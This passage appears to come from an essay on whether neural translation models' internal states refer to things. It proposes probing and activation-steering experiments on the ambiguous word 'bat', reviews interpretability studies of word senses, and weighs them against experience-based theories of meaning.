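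$$\text{measured difference} = (0.89 + 0.56 - 1) \times \text{true difference}$$

so a real improvement of 10 percentage points would look like 4.5. If the judge is more lenient towards some conditions than others, it could also create a difference where there is none.

Images can affect whether a model gives a usable answer. On tasks with several images, GLM-5.2 failed to produce a readable answer 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent on the same questions without images. Researchers should report these failures separately from wrong answers, because a model that fails to finish its reply has not necessarily misunderstood the picture.

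Improvement during training can mislead in much the same way. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes models trained on text and images together. On pictures of text, one model's prediction error fell by 0.83 between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. But replacing the pictures with a plain image never raised the error by more than 0.11, so the model had mostly become better at predicting language.

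Even a real improvement on a carefully designed test is evidence only of better translation or a better grasp of words. Treating it as proof that the words now mean something to the system assumes that performance indicates meaning, which philosophers dispute.

### Changing the state for "bat"

Evidence for reference has to come from inside the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any good theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify which internal states have content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states.

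Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns similar requirements into three tests. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. An experiment could apply all three tests to "bat" in the third translator, which was trained on ambiguous sentences and photographs that showed which meaning was intended.

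Researchers would collect the vectors for "bat" as the system translates "He is holding a bat" with many different photographs. They would then train a small classifier to tell from these vectors whether the photograph shows an animal or sports equipment. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, the vectors contain that information, but the translator might still not use it. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni's internal states contained information about a speaker's gender that the model did not use when judging translations.

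To test whether the translator uses the information, they would change the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{animal}} - \mu_{\text{sport}})$$

Here $h$ is the vector for "bat", $\mu_{\text{animal}}$ and $\mu_{\text{sport}}$ are its averages for the two kinds of photograph, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With a photograph of a cricketer, the translation should change from "Il tient une batte" to "Il tient une chauve-souris". Other words should keep their translations. Harding requires the output to change "in an expected way", so it wouldn't count if the French just got worse. As a control, researchers could add a random vector of the same length, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026). This should not change "batte" to "chauve-souris".

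Researchers would then look for mistakes, such as a photograph of a cricketer at dusk leading the system to translate "bat" as "chauve-souris", the animal. If moving the state vector towards the average for sports equipment changes the translation to "batte", then by Harding's test the state had misrepresented the bat.

The state might still stand for the French word and not the animal. If the system also translates into German, the researchers could test this with "He is holding a bat. It is black." In German, "it" should be "sie" if the bat is an animal (a "Fledermaus") and "er" if it is sports equipment (a "Schläger"). A change to the state worked out from French translations should affect both the German noun and the pronoun. It should also work on sentences without a picture, where words such as "cave" or "umpire" show which meaning is intended. Otherwise the state may represent something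 about photographs but not the meaning of "bat" in text alone.

### What similar experiments have found

Researchers have already done parts of this with text. In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a method from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) to swap concepts during translation. In one example, while a model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they replaced some of its internal vectors with averages from translations of "mill" between other languages. The model wrote "moulin", the French for "mill". Those averages came from neither Estonian nor French, so they must have carried something the languages share.

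*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used GPT-2 to study 53 words with more than one sense. Switching off neurons that responded to one sense raised the model's perplexity by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences using the other. Switching off neurons that didn't distinguish the senses changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) strengthened a sense instead of removing it. For "article", people had suggested substitutes such as "story" and "piece", and strengthening the right sense made such words more probable, while random changes did not.

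Körner and colleagues also found an apparent improvement that didn't make their model a better translator. The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney". Their model translated it as "avocado", but wrote "attorney", the expected answer, after they replaced its internal vectors with averages from many languages. Most of those languages don't use one word for both meanings, so the averages favoured the sense the languages shared. An experiment on "bat" should therefore change animals into sports equipment as often as the reverse, so that a general preference for one sense can't be mistaken for success.

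### What success would leave open

If the changes succeeded, researchers would know which state the translator uses and could predict what it will do. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, they would also need to know why training kept the state. They could train a second, otherwise identical translator on the same sentences and translations, but with the photographs shuffled. If the state appeared only when the photographs helped predict the translation, that would be good evidence that training selected it for the information it carries.

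Deciding what makes the state wrong is harder. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a measure of information can't by itself show that a state is mistaken. Harding takes the standard for correctness from the system's task and deliberately leaves aside whether the task connects the system to the world. A translation system's task rewards agreement with what people wrote, even where they were wrong. If a system writes "Mauer" for the brick wall that Multi30K's translator called "Wand", its internal state may be right about the wall but wrong about what the human translator wrote. Changing the state can't show which of the two it was supposed to track.

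It is also sometimes unclear which system has the state. If one model describes a photograph and another translates with the help of the description, the information about the bat passes through both. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about systems that combine language models with tools and outside memory, and leave open whether content belongs to one model or to the whole system.

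The reference claim requires that pictures be necessary for reference, and the experiment on "bat" would not show this even if it worked perfectly. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on the fourth translator, which was trained on written clues instead of photographs, and not find the state that the first experiment found.

### If meaning requires experience

Someone who thinks meaning requires experience could accept all of these results and still deny that the translator's words mean anything. The experiments would show that one part of a machine controls another usefully and predictably. In Searle's room, somebody could swap a character on the man's desk and predict how his answer would change, but the man would still know no Chinese. In Cojocariu's view, changing a vector cannot give the translator the encounters with bats that a living creature has.

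This position makes no prediction about which French word the system will write, so the experiments can't count against it. They can't establish Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory either, because an untrained system with the same parameters would respond to every change just as the trained one does, even though on that theory it refers to nothing. The choice between the theories depends on arguments about what meaning is.

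*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of why reference matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. People who build translators would benefit from knowing what an internal state tracks, whatever they think about experience. For example, if the state for "bat" the animal responds to darkness, they can expect the system to translate a cricketer's bat as "chauve-souris" when the photograph was taken at dusk, and they can add such photographs to the training data.
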